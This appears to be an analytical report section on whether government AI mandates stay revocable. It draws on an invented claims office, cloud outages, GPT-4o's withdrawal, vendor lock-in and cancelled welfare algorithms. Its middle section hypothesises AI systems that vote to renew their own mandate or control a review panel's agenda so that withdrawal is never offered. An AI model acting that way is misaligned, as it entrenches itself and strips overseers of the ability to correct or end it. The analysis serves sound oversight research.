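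Several organizations can rely on a single decision about universal credit, the UK's monthly payment for people on low incomes. British law already lets a computer decide these claims. Suppose the benefits department let an AI model do so. In England, a claimant with low earnings could use the award to get free medicines from a hospital pharmacy and ask a court to waive the fee for starting a case. Some banks would count the award as income on a loan application. None of these organizations would have to assess the person's income from scratch, because the department would already have done it.

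If Parliament withdrew the AI's authority after five years, a person who applied to the invented claims office just as it recovered would join a queue about 170 working days long. For those eight months, the patient would pay for medicines or apply through a separate low-income scheme, the court would have to read payslips, and the bank would wait. The health service and the courts already run such alternatives for poor people who receive no benefit, but they would probably struggle if everyone in the queue used them at once.

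The pharmacy, the court and the bank need a decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. If human staff could decide claims as quickly, these organizations would not notice the change. Their reliance therefore makes a low capacity to return to human decisions more harmful, but it matters little where that capacity is high.

When an AI mandate takes over an existing function, everyone who already relied on that function relies on the AI system from the start. A new spending program starts without beneficiaries, and they need time to build their plans around it. This difference is a reason to expect the AI mandate to become hard to end sooner than a new benefit would, though that is an inference and doesn't apply to AI systems that do something no agency did before.

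### Why nobody can count the dependents

The department knows its claimants and the public bodies it shares data with, but not which banks or landlords have accepted a claimant's award letter. A bank that accepted one may not know that an AI system decided the claim. Each organization knows only its immediate suppliers and customers, so nobody has a list of everyone a shutdown would hurt.

Reviewers who leave these people out will overestimate how much time they have. In the invented claims office, the reviewers could tolerate a backlog of one million claims, a limit they passed after about two and a half years. If every two delayed claims also held up one decision elsewhere, and the reviewers minded that delay just as much, they would pass their limit after about one year and ten months. At a two-year review, they would see a backlog of 0.76 million claims and believe they could still stop,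 although the full count of delayed claims and decisions would be about 1.15 million.

The owner of a system does not always know who depends on it. Amazon Web Services, which rents computing to other organizations, had an outage of about fourteen and a half hours on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the automated system that maintains the address records other computers use to find a database called DynamoDB. Two copies of a program were updating the records at the same time. One had fallen behind and overwrote a new set of addresses with an old set, which the other copy then deleted as out of date. That left the address record empty, and the software could not repair it.

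Engineers restored the record in a little over two and a half hours, but the disruption went on for almost twelve more hours. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. When it tried to reconnect with them all, so much work piled up that it stopped making progress. The engineers had no established procedure for this and eventually limited new requests and restarted machines. Each later repair also released a backlog that overloaded something else.

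An AWS fault in Virginia disrupted Snapchat, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, Lloyds Bank and the UK's tax authority (Salmon, 2025, *AWS outage sparks global disruption across banking & services*). The German broadcaster DW called it the most significant internet disruption since the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, which crippled computers in hospitals, banks and airports. Some customers of Redshift, an Amazon database, could not log in from any region for about an hour and a half, because a defect made every region consult a service in Virginia. Since Amazon calls this a defect, presumably nobody had intended customers elsewhere to depend on Virginia in that way.

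Amazon then switched off the automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. It could do so because it owned the system and evidently had another way to maintain the records. A bank that relied on Amazon had no comparable option that day.

More recent outages have affected the kinds of organization in the universal credit example. A power failure at a Google data center in London on 20 October 2026 disrupted UK banks (Euronews, *Power outage hits Google Cloud services disrupting UK banks*, 2026) and court video systems (CityNews, *The Outage Flu of 2026*, 2026). When Microsoft's email and office services failed on 12 and 13 November, British police forces could not receive online crime reports and pharmacists warned of delayed prescriptions. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* puts the insured losses at an estimated $300 million to $500 million. That figure omits much of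 the harm to patients and the public, because nobody has to insure against a late prescription. AI companies depend on other companies too, and *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists OpenAI among the organizations that the Microsoft outage affected.

### When several AI providers failed together

On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. OpenAI fixed a routing error in ChatGPT after about 34 minutes, but a second disruption followed. Some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, blamed a failure at its computing center in Memphis and apologized to its "impacted compute partners", other companies that run their work there.

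The coding tool Cursor had trouble that morning and blamed the failures of Grok and Claude, according to International Business Times Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Cursor uses models from several companies, which should protect it when one of them fails. The 340,000 reports are complaints about ChatGPT on the tracking site Downdetector, so they presumably leave out most people who were using other products built on OpenAI's models and had no reason to blame ChatGPT.

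CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* notes that the providers identified no common cause, so the failures may have been a coincidence or may have come from a shared dependency that outsiders can't see. An agency with contracts for two AI systems would face the same uncertainty. It might count on one system as a backup for the other and learn only during an outage that both ran in the same building.

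Like other short outages, these failures are better evidence of how widely the effects of a shutdown would spread than of how much harm it would do after a month, when some affected organizations would have found other methods and others would have run out of money.

### Scattered users and concentrated defenders

An AI mandate might be easier to end if the organizations that depend on it are hidden and scattered. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups often fail to defend interests their members share. Members benefit from a successful campaign even if they did nothing, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. A small group whose members each have a lot at stake is more likely to organize.

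Suppose five suppliers would each gain $10 million if a mandate were renewed, and two million users would each lose $50 if it ended. Together, the users have $100 million at stake, twice the suppliers' total. A $1 million campaign would raise the chance of renewal by 20 percentage points, which is worth $2 million to each supplier, so any one of them would pay for the whole campaign. A user who gave $1 to it would raise their own expected benefit by about a thousandth of a cent.

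By this reasoning, the pharmacies, courts and banks in the universal credit example would be poor defenders of the AI system, because each would lose only a little without it and most would not be following the renewal debate. Farm subsidies and defense contracts benefit much more concentrated groups, so an AI mandate might have fewer effective defenders than those programs, at least at first.

AI mandates do have some concentrated beneficiaries, including the company that supplies the system and the officials who would otherwise have to do the work. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, imagines employees of AI companies, service firms and infrastructure providers joining AI entrepreneurs in an "AI-loyalist" bloc that defends further dependence. Such a bloc need not include any users, since the suppliers would campaign whether or not anyone downstream cared.

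Scattered users also feel a shutdown immediately. A patient who has to pay for medicine today because of the shutdown doesn't need a campaign to explain the loss, whereas people have to imagine the future losses from a repeal that a legislature is still debating. Complaining can take only a phone call or an online post, so users have much less incentive to leave the work to others.

Olson's argument mostly concerns what happens before a decision, but users get angry after it. If dependence on an AI system is scattered, legislators could therefore withdraw its mandate without much opposition, then restore it within weeks when complaints arrived.

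### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o is a small test of this idea. GPT-4o had been the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed it for most users. The company brought it back within 24 hours after paying customers asked for it, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

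The protest had no prior organization and seems to have involved few people. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) collected 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #Keep4o between 6 and 14 August. They came from only 381 accounts, while ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. Many more people probably complained elsewhere, but the protesters were still a tiny share of those who had lost the model.

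About 13% of the posts described dependence on the model for work, such as a creative business built around it. About 27% expressed personal attachment, often describing the model as a friend. Lai also found that posts describing the change as a loss of choice were more likely to present the protest as a matter of rights. This correlation doesn't show that giving users a choice would have prevented the protest.

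OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. Users protested again, but this time the company was determined to go ahead (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Fortune*, 2026). The campaign had continued in the meantime. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), independent researcher Yiwen Wu found 61,846 original posts with the campaign's hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026.

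OpenAI (2026) explained that users had asked in August for more time to move their work and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It had since adjusted the personality of its newer models, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure makes the move look easier than it was, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers and most users could not have chosen it. Still, 0.1% is 100,000 people for every 100 million users, and their objections did not stop OpenAI from retiring the model.

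OpenAI treated organizations more gently than individuals when it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Business, enterprise and education customers could keep using the model inside their own customized versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, seven weeks longer than individuals, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers could still build products on GPT-4o, although Wu notes that OpenAI withdrew their access to its most recent version on 17 February. This fits Olson's prediction that a few large customers get more attention than many small ones, but OpenAI may have thought that companies needed more time to switch.

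*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of the August reaction, suggests that it is effectively too late to regulate a model's behavior once attachment to it has spread. The model's retirement six months later counts against a strong version of that claim. Scattered users had reversed OpenAI's sudden withdrawal of the model, but they could not prevent its retirement after OpenAI had offered a substitute, allowed time and waited for most people to move.

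The GPT-4o case is a much weaker guide to AI mandates. Everyone who lost GPT-4o could use another OpenAI model the same day, so nobody had to go back to working without AI. Customers could also cancel their subscriptions, which gave the company a reason to listen, whereas a person waiting for a benefit decision can't take the claim to another government. Few people will feel affection for a claims system, so the more relevant posts are the 13% that described dependence for work.

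A government could copy OpenAI's gradual approach by returning a few more claims to human staff each month, but only if it had staff who could decide them. An agency without such staff would have to switch the system off before it could replace it, and scattered users have the most influence when that happens.

### Reviewers who depend on AI themselves

The people who decide whether to renew an AI mandate may use AI to read submissions and draft options. They could then depend on the same kind of system they are judging, or even on the same supplier. Agencies have long supplied much of the evidence for their own renewal, as with Section 702, but members of Congress read that evidence and voted themselves.

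Moon and Boudreaux (2026) offer a way to measure this in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by the research organization RAND. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can determine the outcome when they agree, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if losing any one member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and whether they consist of people or AI systems.

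One account describes three ways people can lose power over decisions. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power and join the groups that can determine the outcome. In AI agenda control, AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide.

A five-member panel that decides by majority vote illustrates AI enfranchisement, though this example is not from the RAND report. Any three members who agree can decide the outcome, and there are ten possible groups of three. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that AI members always vote to renew an AI mandate, while each human member independently has a 60% chance of voting to end it.

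| AI members | Majorities made up only of people | Chance that the panel ends the mandate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 of 10 | 68% |
| 1 | 4 of 10 | 48% |
| 2 | 1 of 10 | 22% |
| 3 | 0 of 10 | 0% |

In a five-member body, the first AI member removes six of the ten possible all-human majorities, more than any later one. With two AI members, people still hold most of the seats, but all three people must agree to overrule the AI members. With three AI members, people can't end the mandate even if they are unanimous.

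The last column depends heavily on the assumption about how AI members vote. If they voted to end the mandate 60% of the time, independently of everyone else, the chance would stay at 68% in every row. The number of all-human majorities would still fall, because that column measures who can decide, regardless of how they would vote. Even if an AI member votes as people do today, its replacement may vote differently at the next review.

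Disenfranchisement would work differently on the same panel. If the government cut the panel from five people to three, it would remain entirely human, but any two members could decide, so fewer people's agreement would matter. If the remaining reviewers then had ten times as many programs to examine, they would probably accept whatever an AI system had prepared.

An AI system that controls the panel's agenda could change its decisions without changing its members. Suppose three of the five human members would prefer to return claims to human staff over three years, but an AI system drafts the list of options and includes only renewal with or without new audits. The panel then renews the mandate. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the three mechanisms because people would not know about the options the system had left out.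 A panel could protect itself by having human staff write the list, or by requiring that it always include withdrawal.

Moon and Boudreaux also identify a mathematical end state in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. People could still be in control in that state. For example, a panel of five people that required unanimity would have only one minimal coalition, consisting of all five. Interpreting the measure therefore requires knowing whether the coalition's members are people or AI systems.

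Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to recover from an end state controlled by AI. The AI systems would have to agree to return power, people might no longer have the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many decisions would be expensive and complicated. The last two reasons already apply to a single claims office. The first applies only if AI systems have real power over their own renewal, a much larger step than letting them decide claims.

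The RAND model is a set of measurements, not a forecast, and does not estimate how quickly any actual panel is losing power. Formal AI voting members are an unlikely danger for legislatures in the near term, since a legislature would have to vote to seat them. AI could gain control of the agenda without any vote, through staff who use it to summarize evidence. Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks an AI system handles. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require maintaining the expertise to do it.

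### Many AI mandates at once

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and co-authors, 2025) extends this concern to whole societies. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. If AI takes over those roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to human interests, and people will have less power to make them respond, even if no AI system sets out to seize power. Losses in one area also make losses in another harder to resist. For example, a company that no longer needs workers can lobby for rules that suit it, and a government that no longer needs those workers' taxes has less reason to listen to them.

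Applied to AI mandates, the argument implies that an agency could lose its alternatives along with its own skills. In the universal credit example, the court could fall back on reading payslips if the department's decisions stopped. If the court had also handed that work to an AI system from the same supplier, neither body could cover for the other. Reviews that examine one mandate at a time would miss this, because each mandate could look revocable as long as the others stayed in place.

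Competition could also push institutions to rely on AI even when nobody wants the result. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI in practice, describes teams of people and AI whose work drifts away from the values the people would express on their own. Such teams could still take over important work if they are cheaper or more capable than people working alone.

Jedlička objects that Kulveit and his co-authors include only the feedback that makes things worse, although people also interpret what is happening to them, organize and fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios may use AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize than the machine-breakers were. Kulveit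 and his co-authors consider revolt, but Jedlička thinks they give it too little attention and assume that AI-assisted security forces would contain it.

Public resistance is a strong reason to doubt that a global loss of control will arrive smoothly, but a weaker guide to what will happen in a single office. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The Hollywood writers had leverage because studios still needed them, and caseworkers who strike after an agency has stopped needing them will have much less. The public can also resist the withdrawal of an AI system, as users did when they organized to keep GPT-4o. Opponents of an AI mandate are likely to have the most influence before the office depends on the system.

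Jedlička also accepts that early choices can become locked in, and gives the width of railway tracks as an example. Parliament settled a long dispute over track width with the Gauge Act of 1846, and Britain still uses the same standard. Parliament could change it with an ordinary law, but the cost of rebuilding the network makes that very unlikely.

Kulveit and his co-authors' broader conclusion needs much more evidence than the claim about one office. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step from delegated authority to permanent disempowerment needs separate support. Outages and downstream dependence are evidence that withdrawing an AI system can be disruptive, but not that a whole society would lose every way of recovering.

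Differences between countries could preserve a way to train human caseworkers again. Jedlička expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules. If one country still had people deciding benefit claims, another could study its training methods or hire its instructors. Benefit law differs between countries, so the new caseworkers would still have to learn their own country's rules.

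## Whether competition and interchangeable systems keep AI grants revocable

An agency that has replaced its caseworkers with AI can drop the system without waiting to hire new staff if another company sells one that works. Congress can't replace Section 702 surveillance this way, because only a government can compel a phone company to hand over messages. State pensions have private competitors, but older workers can't switch to them in time. If AI systems are easy to swap, an AI mandate might stay revocable for longer than a surveillance power or a state pension.

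### Why changing models could be easy

People instruct modern AI models in ordinary language, so an agency can reuse the instructions it wrote for one model with another. It can also put a common interface between its software and the model. The interface sends each claim to whichever model the agency has chosen and returns the answer in a fixed format, so the agency can switch models without changing the rest of its software. Engineers call this modularity, which means dividing a system into parts with fixed connections so that each can be replaced separately. Amazon and Microsoft both sell access to models from several developers through a common interface.

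Buyers nearly always have a good alternative. The research organization Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and the leader has since changed 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. At that pace, the leader would change more than ten times in a two-year review interval.

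Some developers also publish their models' parameters, so anyone can download and run these "open-weight" models. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. By August, in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the same coding and agent tasks as the leading closed ones. An agency that keeps its own copy of such a model has an unusually secure way to leave a supplier, because no supplier can retire the copy or raise its price.

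Open models lag further behind closed ones in some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Even so, a claims office that was satisfied with the best closed model of a year ago could probably get similar quality from an open one now.

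Competition should also weaken the incumbent supplier politically. A supplier that could lose its contract next year can't demand much from the agency it supplies. Its rivals also have a motive to tell legislators about its mistakes, while a pension agency has no competitor with that motive.

### What a new supplier would have to redo

Benchmark scores are a poor guide to whether two models would decide the same claim the same way. Suppose an office only approves or refuses claims, and two models each get 3% of them wrong. If their errors never fall on the same claims, they disagree on 6%, or 600 of the 10,000 claims the hypothetical claims office receives each day. Switching models would correct 300 wrong decisions a day and introduce 300 new ones. The error rate would stay the same, but the agency would need to identify the 300 claims it would newly get wrong before it could defend the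 change in court.

Part of an agency's investment in an AI system is the instructions its staff write for the model. Staff who spend a year rewording them until the model handles foreign pensions correctly have fitted them to that model's weaknesses, and the next model will have different ones. They have also learned where the old system tends to go wrong, so for a while they will check the new one in the wrong places. The test cases they have built up should be easier to move, provided the agency holds them rather than the supplier.

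Security approval doesn't transfer either. OMB memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), restates the rule that an AI system run by or for a US agency needs an authorization to operate before deployment. A rival system therefore has to pass its own review, even if it does the same job.

The supplier may also hold the records of past decisions in its own format. If it trained a special version of its model on the agency's claims, it may keep that version when the contract ends.

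These tasks probably take months, which is still much quicker than training a new generation of caseworkers. An agency could do most of them in advance by keeping a second system tested and authorized. It would then have to pay for a reserve it hopes never to use, and a finance ministry might cut that reserve as readily as it would cut spare caseworkers.

### How rarely cloud customers leave

The best evidence on how often organizations change suppliers comes from cloud computing, which many of them rent to run their software, including AI. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority found in its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) that fewer than 1% of customers switch provider each year. That is no faster than Congress ended domestic programs in their first decade, about 1% a year.

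The comparison is loose, since a satisfied customer has no reason to leave. But the CMA found that customers also stay because switching is hard. Providers charge "egress fees" for moving data out. Their services also differ enough that customers struggle to compare or substitute them, and staff skills often don't carry over. Many customers think switching isn't worth it. The CMA concluded that these barriers lock customers into their first choice of provider. Microsoft and Amazon each held 30% to 40% of the market for basic cloud computing in the UK and the European Economic Area, and both had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years.

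Using several clouds at once is more common than switching providers, but small and medium-sized customers seldom do it, and large ones still spend most of their cloud budget with one provider.

AI models may be easier to replace. A model doesn't need to store much of the customer's data, and an office can send the same claim to two models and compare the answers. An agency that changes models within one cloud also avoids most of the barriers that the CMA describes. But it still depends on the cloud company, which decides what models to offer.

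Switching clouds may also be getting cheaper. Amazon and Microsoft have committed to drop egress fees for UK customers who switch, over a period of at least 180 days, and to build direct connections between their data centers, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). The CMA also expects AI coding agents to reduce the engineering work of moving somewhat, so AI may make it easier to leave an AI supplier. The CMA cautioned in March that the effect on customers' choices remained to be seen, and it planned to review progress after six months.

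### Rules meant to keep switching cheap

M-25-22 has applied to US agencies' new AI contracts, and to options that extend old ones, since the end of September 2025. Agencies must include terms against vendor lock-in, where changing suppliers becomes too expensive. These terms can include transfer of knowledge to the agency, portable data and models, rights to code written under the contract, and transparent prices. Contracts must let the agency regularly test the system on its own data, which the supplier should not be able to see. An agency that decides not to extend a contract should agree with the supplier on the format of its data and when access will end.

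M-25-22 exempts the intelligence agencies, national security systems and common commercial products with AI built in, such as word processors. Staff can come to rely on such products before anyone writes an AI contract. The memorandum's lock-in terms concern switching to other vendors, and none of them requires an agency to keep people who could do the work. The closest it comes to function withdrawal is a request that agencies set criteria, where practicable, for ending a system's use. An agency could meet those criteria and still have no staff to take over the work.

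The EU's Data Act, which took effect for cloud and similar online services in September 2025, gives customers more definite rights. A customer can leave on no more than two months' notice. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. From 12 January 2027, providers may no longer charge for switching. The Act was written mainly for cloud computing, but its definition of these services is probably broad enough to cover many AI models sold online.

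The ban on charges does not cover services built mostly to one customer's specification, which could include an AI system made for a single benefits agency. Providers may also withhold trade secrets, so a customer would probably not get the specially trained version of a model. The Act is likely to help most with standard products, which were already the easiest to replace.

### When the supplier leaves first

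A supplier in a competitive market can drop a customer too. On 14 August 2026, SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor, the multi-model coding tool. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November. The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would comply with OpenAI's terms because Musk's companies had broken contracts before.

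Cursor was unusually well protected against losing OpenAI's models. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, put OpenAI's share of user traffic at about 5%, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*, though he had an interest in playing down the loss. Developers could still have reached the models through their own OpenAI accounts or through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reported that Anthropic promised more computing power for its own models in Cursor.

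The cutoff never happened. OpenAI extended access past the deadline and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December, with stronger protections on how OpenAI's models and their outputs are used (*OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026)). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the tool, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build that week, now offers the entire GPT-6 family.

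The dispute supports the case for competition only for a customer that already runs several models. An office with one model would have had 76 days to find another. In that time, the hypothetical claims office could rebuild enough human capacity to process about 1,250 claims a day. After three years of automation, it would be 7,500 claims a day short, so it would need a rival system by the deadline.

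Suppliers have cut off customers that were also competitors. Anthropic restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to its Claude models in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI might buy the company, and revoked OpenAI's access two months later, according to AI Central's *Access Revoked*. A benefits agency is unlikely to compete with its supplier, but it often buys through a contractor, and another company could buy that contractor, as SpaceX bought Cursor. The agency could then lose its model over a dispute it had no part in.

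### The Post Office and Horizon

Replacing a supplier can take years even when the customer badly wants to leave. In 1999 the state-owned British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system run by the Japanese company Fujitsu, in its branches. Faults in the software made money appear to be missing, and courts wrongly convicted around 1,000 people, according to The Independent's *Post Office extends deal to use scandal-hit Horizon software*. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon contained "bugs, errors and defects" and that there was a material risk that they had caused the shortfalls.

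The Post Office still uses a version of Horizon. Around 2021 it announced plans for an in-house replacement, which it abandoned in 2025 because of rising costs and complexity. It then sought outside suppliers for two contracts together worth £492 million, according to TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system*. It is paying Fujitsu £47 million to extend the Horizon contract for the year to March 2027 (The London Economic's *Post Office pay £47m to extend Horizon IT contract for another year*). It has chosen Accenture and One View Commerce to take over eventually (LBC's *Fujitsu allowed to bid for Government contracts despite Horizon fallout*). But at the end of June it put off signing the contract for new till software for the third time, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* (2026).

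By the time the current extension ends, more than seven years will have passed since the High Court's judgment. The Post Office had a strong motive to leave, other companies to buy from, and no lost skill to rebuild, since both the abandoned project and the new contracts were for another computer system. The government blames past under-investment. In any of those years, though, the Post Office could reasonably have concluded that its branches could not trade without Horizon, and each extension gave Fujitsu another year.

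Horizon is harder to replace than an AI model because it was custom-built in the 1990s and does the accounts for thousands of branches. In a claims office, the model that judges each claim would be one part of a larger system, similar to Horizon, that also stores records, sends payments and handles appeals. An agency that owns the larger system and rents only the model could change models in months, but one that buys everything from a single company might take as long as the Post Office. An agency therefore has to insist on modularity at the start, and the supplier has a reason to resist it.

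### Easier to replace, harder to withdraw

In the invented claims office, staff capacity halves every 18 months and reviewers will accept a backlog of up to one million claims. Suppose a rival system starts work one month after a shutdown. Until then, the remaining staff decide as many claims as they can, and the office hires nobody.

| System stopped after | Backlog if the work returns to people | Backlog if a rival takes over after one month |
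|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.29 million | 0.08 million |
| 3 years | 1.18 million | 0.16 million |
| 5 years | 1.70 million | 0.19 million |

If a rival is ready, the reviewers never lose the power to dismiss a supplier. Even if the office had no caseworkers left, the backlog would take almost five months to reach one million. Replacing a provider therefore depends on whether the office can change systems within about five months, however old the mandate is. But the Data Act allows transitions of up to seven months.

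An office can avoid a backlog by running the old system until the new one is ready. Whether that is acceptable depends on why the office is replacing the system. Waiting harms nobody if the supplier is merely expensive, but if the system is refusing valid claims, applicants are harmed during the transition, as the people who ran Post Office branches were.

Competition helps reviewers much less when they want to return the work to people, and it may make that harder. Rival suppliers keep raising the value of AI-assisted work, and the higher that value, the longer it takes for the gains from returning to human work to outweigh the losses, as the estimates based on Lambiotte's learning rule showed.

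That matters most when reviewers worry about something average quality doesn't measure, such as a small risk of a very large failure or decisions that nobody can explain. Each improvement in the average means they would give up more quality by acting on that worry. It also gives the office less reason to keep its own people in practice, as in the model by Singh, Ghosh and Dai.

The politics probably change in the same direction. Suppliers compete for the contract, but all of them want the work to stay with AI. A company that lost the last competition will criticize the winner's system, but it has no reason to argue for hiring caseworkers because it hopes to win next time. Reviewers could therefore hear well-funded criticism of every supplier and almost no criticism of the decision to give the work to AI. A caseworkers' union might oppose that decision, but its membership shrinks as the office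 automates.

Better models could also help people take the work back. In the claims office, faster retraining greatly delays the point of no return, so an AI tutor that trained caseworkers twice as fast would help a lot. But trials of AI in learning have had mixed results, so the office couldn't count on that, and reviewers who had just withdrawn a system might not trust a similar one to teach. It would be quicker to let people decide claims from a rival model's drafts. That would restore their legal authority, but the office would still depend on a model.

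### When every model has the same fault

The backlogs in the last column of the table are small only if at least one rival model doesn't share the fault. If all the available models share it, the office has only its own staff to turn to, and the reviewers lose their choice as early as they would without competition.

Models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg compared more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models both answered wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Benchmark questions differ from benefit claims, but the finding suggests that an agency may not fix its model's mistakes by switching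 to a competitor's.

One likely reason is that developers train their models on much the same text. They also train new models on the outputs of each other's older ones, a process called distillation. Musk admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI had done this with OpenAI's models and called the practice an industry standard, according to AI Central. A flaw in a widely copied model could therefore appear in competing models, including open-weight ones.

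Similarity between models also makes replacement less disruptive but less useful. If the two models with 3% error rates made identical mistakes, the office could switch overnight without changing any decisions, and the same 300 people a day would still get wrong decisions. Switching corrects all 300 errors only if the models' mistakes never overlap, which is also when it disrupts the most people.

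Some objections apply to every model. A court might rule that a person must decide certain claims, or the public might stop accepting machine decisions after a scandal. The Pentagon's removal of Claude, by contrast, targeted one company's model, and competition makes that kind of withdrawal easier.

Reviewers can check whether rival systems share faults before an agency needs a replacement. An agency that already tests its system on its own past claims, in line with M-25-22, could run two or three rivals on the same claims to see whether they make the same mistakes. This catches only mistakes that somebody has already identified. To find the others, the agency needs correct answers that did not come from a model. It can get them by having experienced caseworkers decide a sample of claims without seeing the system's decisions.

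## What happened when governments removed automated systems

Governments have dropped automated systems fairly often. *Automating Public Services: Learning from Cancelled Systems*, a 2022 study by Joanna Redden, Jessica Brand, Ina Sander and Harry Warne from the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University, found 61 systems that public bodies in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had paused or cancelled. Many scored people for risk, such as the risk that a claimant was committing fraud or that a parent would neglect a child.

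In about half of the cases, one reason for removal was that the agency doubted the system worked. The next most common reasons were protests by civil society groups, critical press investigations and lawsuits, and an agency often faced several of these at once.

The study predates ChatGPT, and few of the systems had anything like an AI mandate. Most advised staff who still did the work. In 2019 the London borough of Hackney dropped a tool for predicting which children were at risk, and its social workers went on assessing families as before. In February 2020 a Dutch court ruled that SyRI, which combined government databases to flag possible benefit fraud, violated the right to private life. The government stopped using it, and fraud inspectors still had their ordinary methods.

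### Work that could wait

Australia's Robodebt is a harder test because it ran for more than four years on a very large scale. The government started it in July 2015 and automated it more fully in 2016. The welfare agency took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. If the two differed, the agency presumed an overpayment and left the person to disprove it. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which they had correctly claimed benefits.

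In November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court, the government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone. Six months later it promised to refund about 470,000 debts, worth A$721 million. Staff returned to the pre-2015 practice of asking for evidence such as payslips before raising a debt.

Before Robodebt, staff checked about 20,000 cases a year. At its peak, the scheme sent out about that many notices a week, so by that measure the staff's fallback capacity was about 2%. The government could still stop the scheme at once, because no citizen was worse off when the other 98% of notices went unsent. The government did lose money it had budgeted for. Low fallback capacity makes a system hard to withdraw only if somebody needs the work or the law requires it.

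Michigan's unemployment agency stopped a similar system after cutting its staff by about a third. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the agency used its MiDAS software to accuse about 40,000 people of fraud. When staff rechecked some 22,000 of the fully automatic decisions, they found no fraud in 93% of them. The agency was short of staff for this work, which took about two years. But it could delay new accusations, as was the case with Robodebt's notices.

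England needed an immediate replacement when it dropped an automated grading system in August 2020. The pandemic had stopped that summer's school exams, so the exam regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to set grades for A-levels, the exams that decide university places. The model lowered nearly 40% of the grades that teachers had proposed. After four days of protest, the government abandoned the model's results and let students keep their teachers' grades. It could switch overnight because Ofqual had already collected teachers' grades for every student as an input to the model. An agency that automates benefit claims has no human decisions to fall back on unless it pays caseworkers to decide the same claims.

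### How Claude entered the Pentagon's classified work

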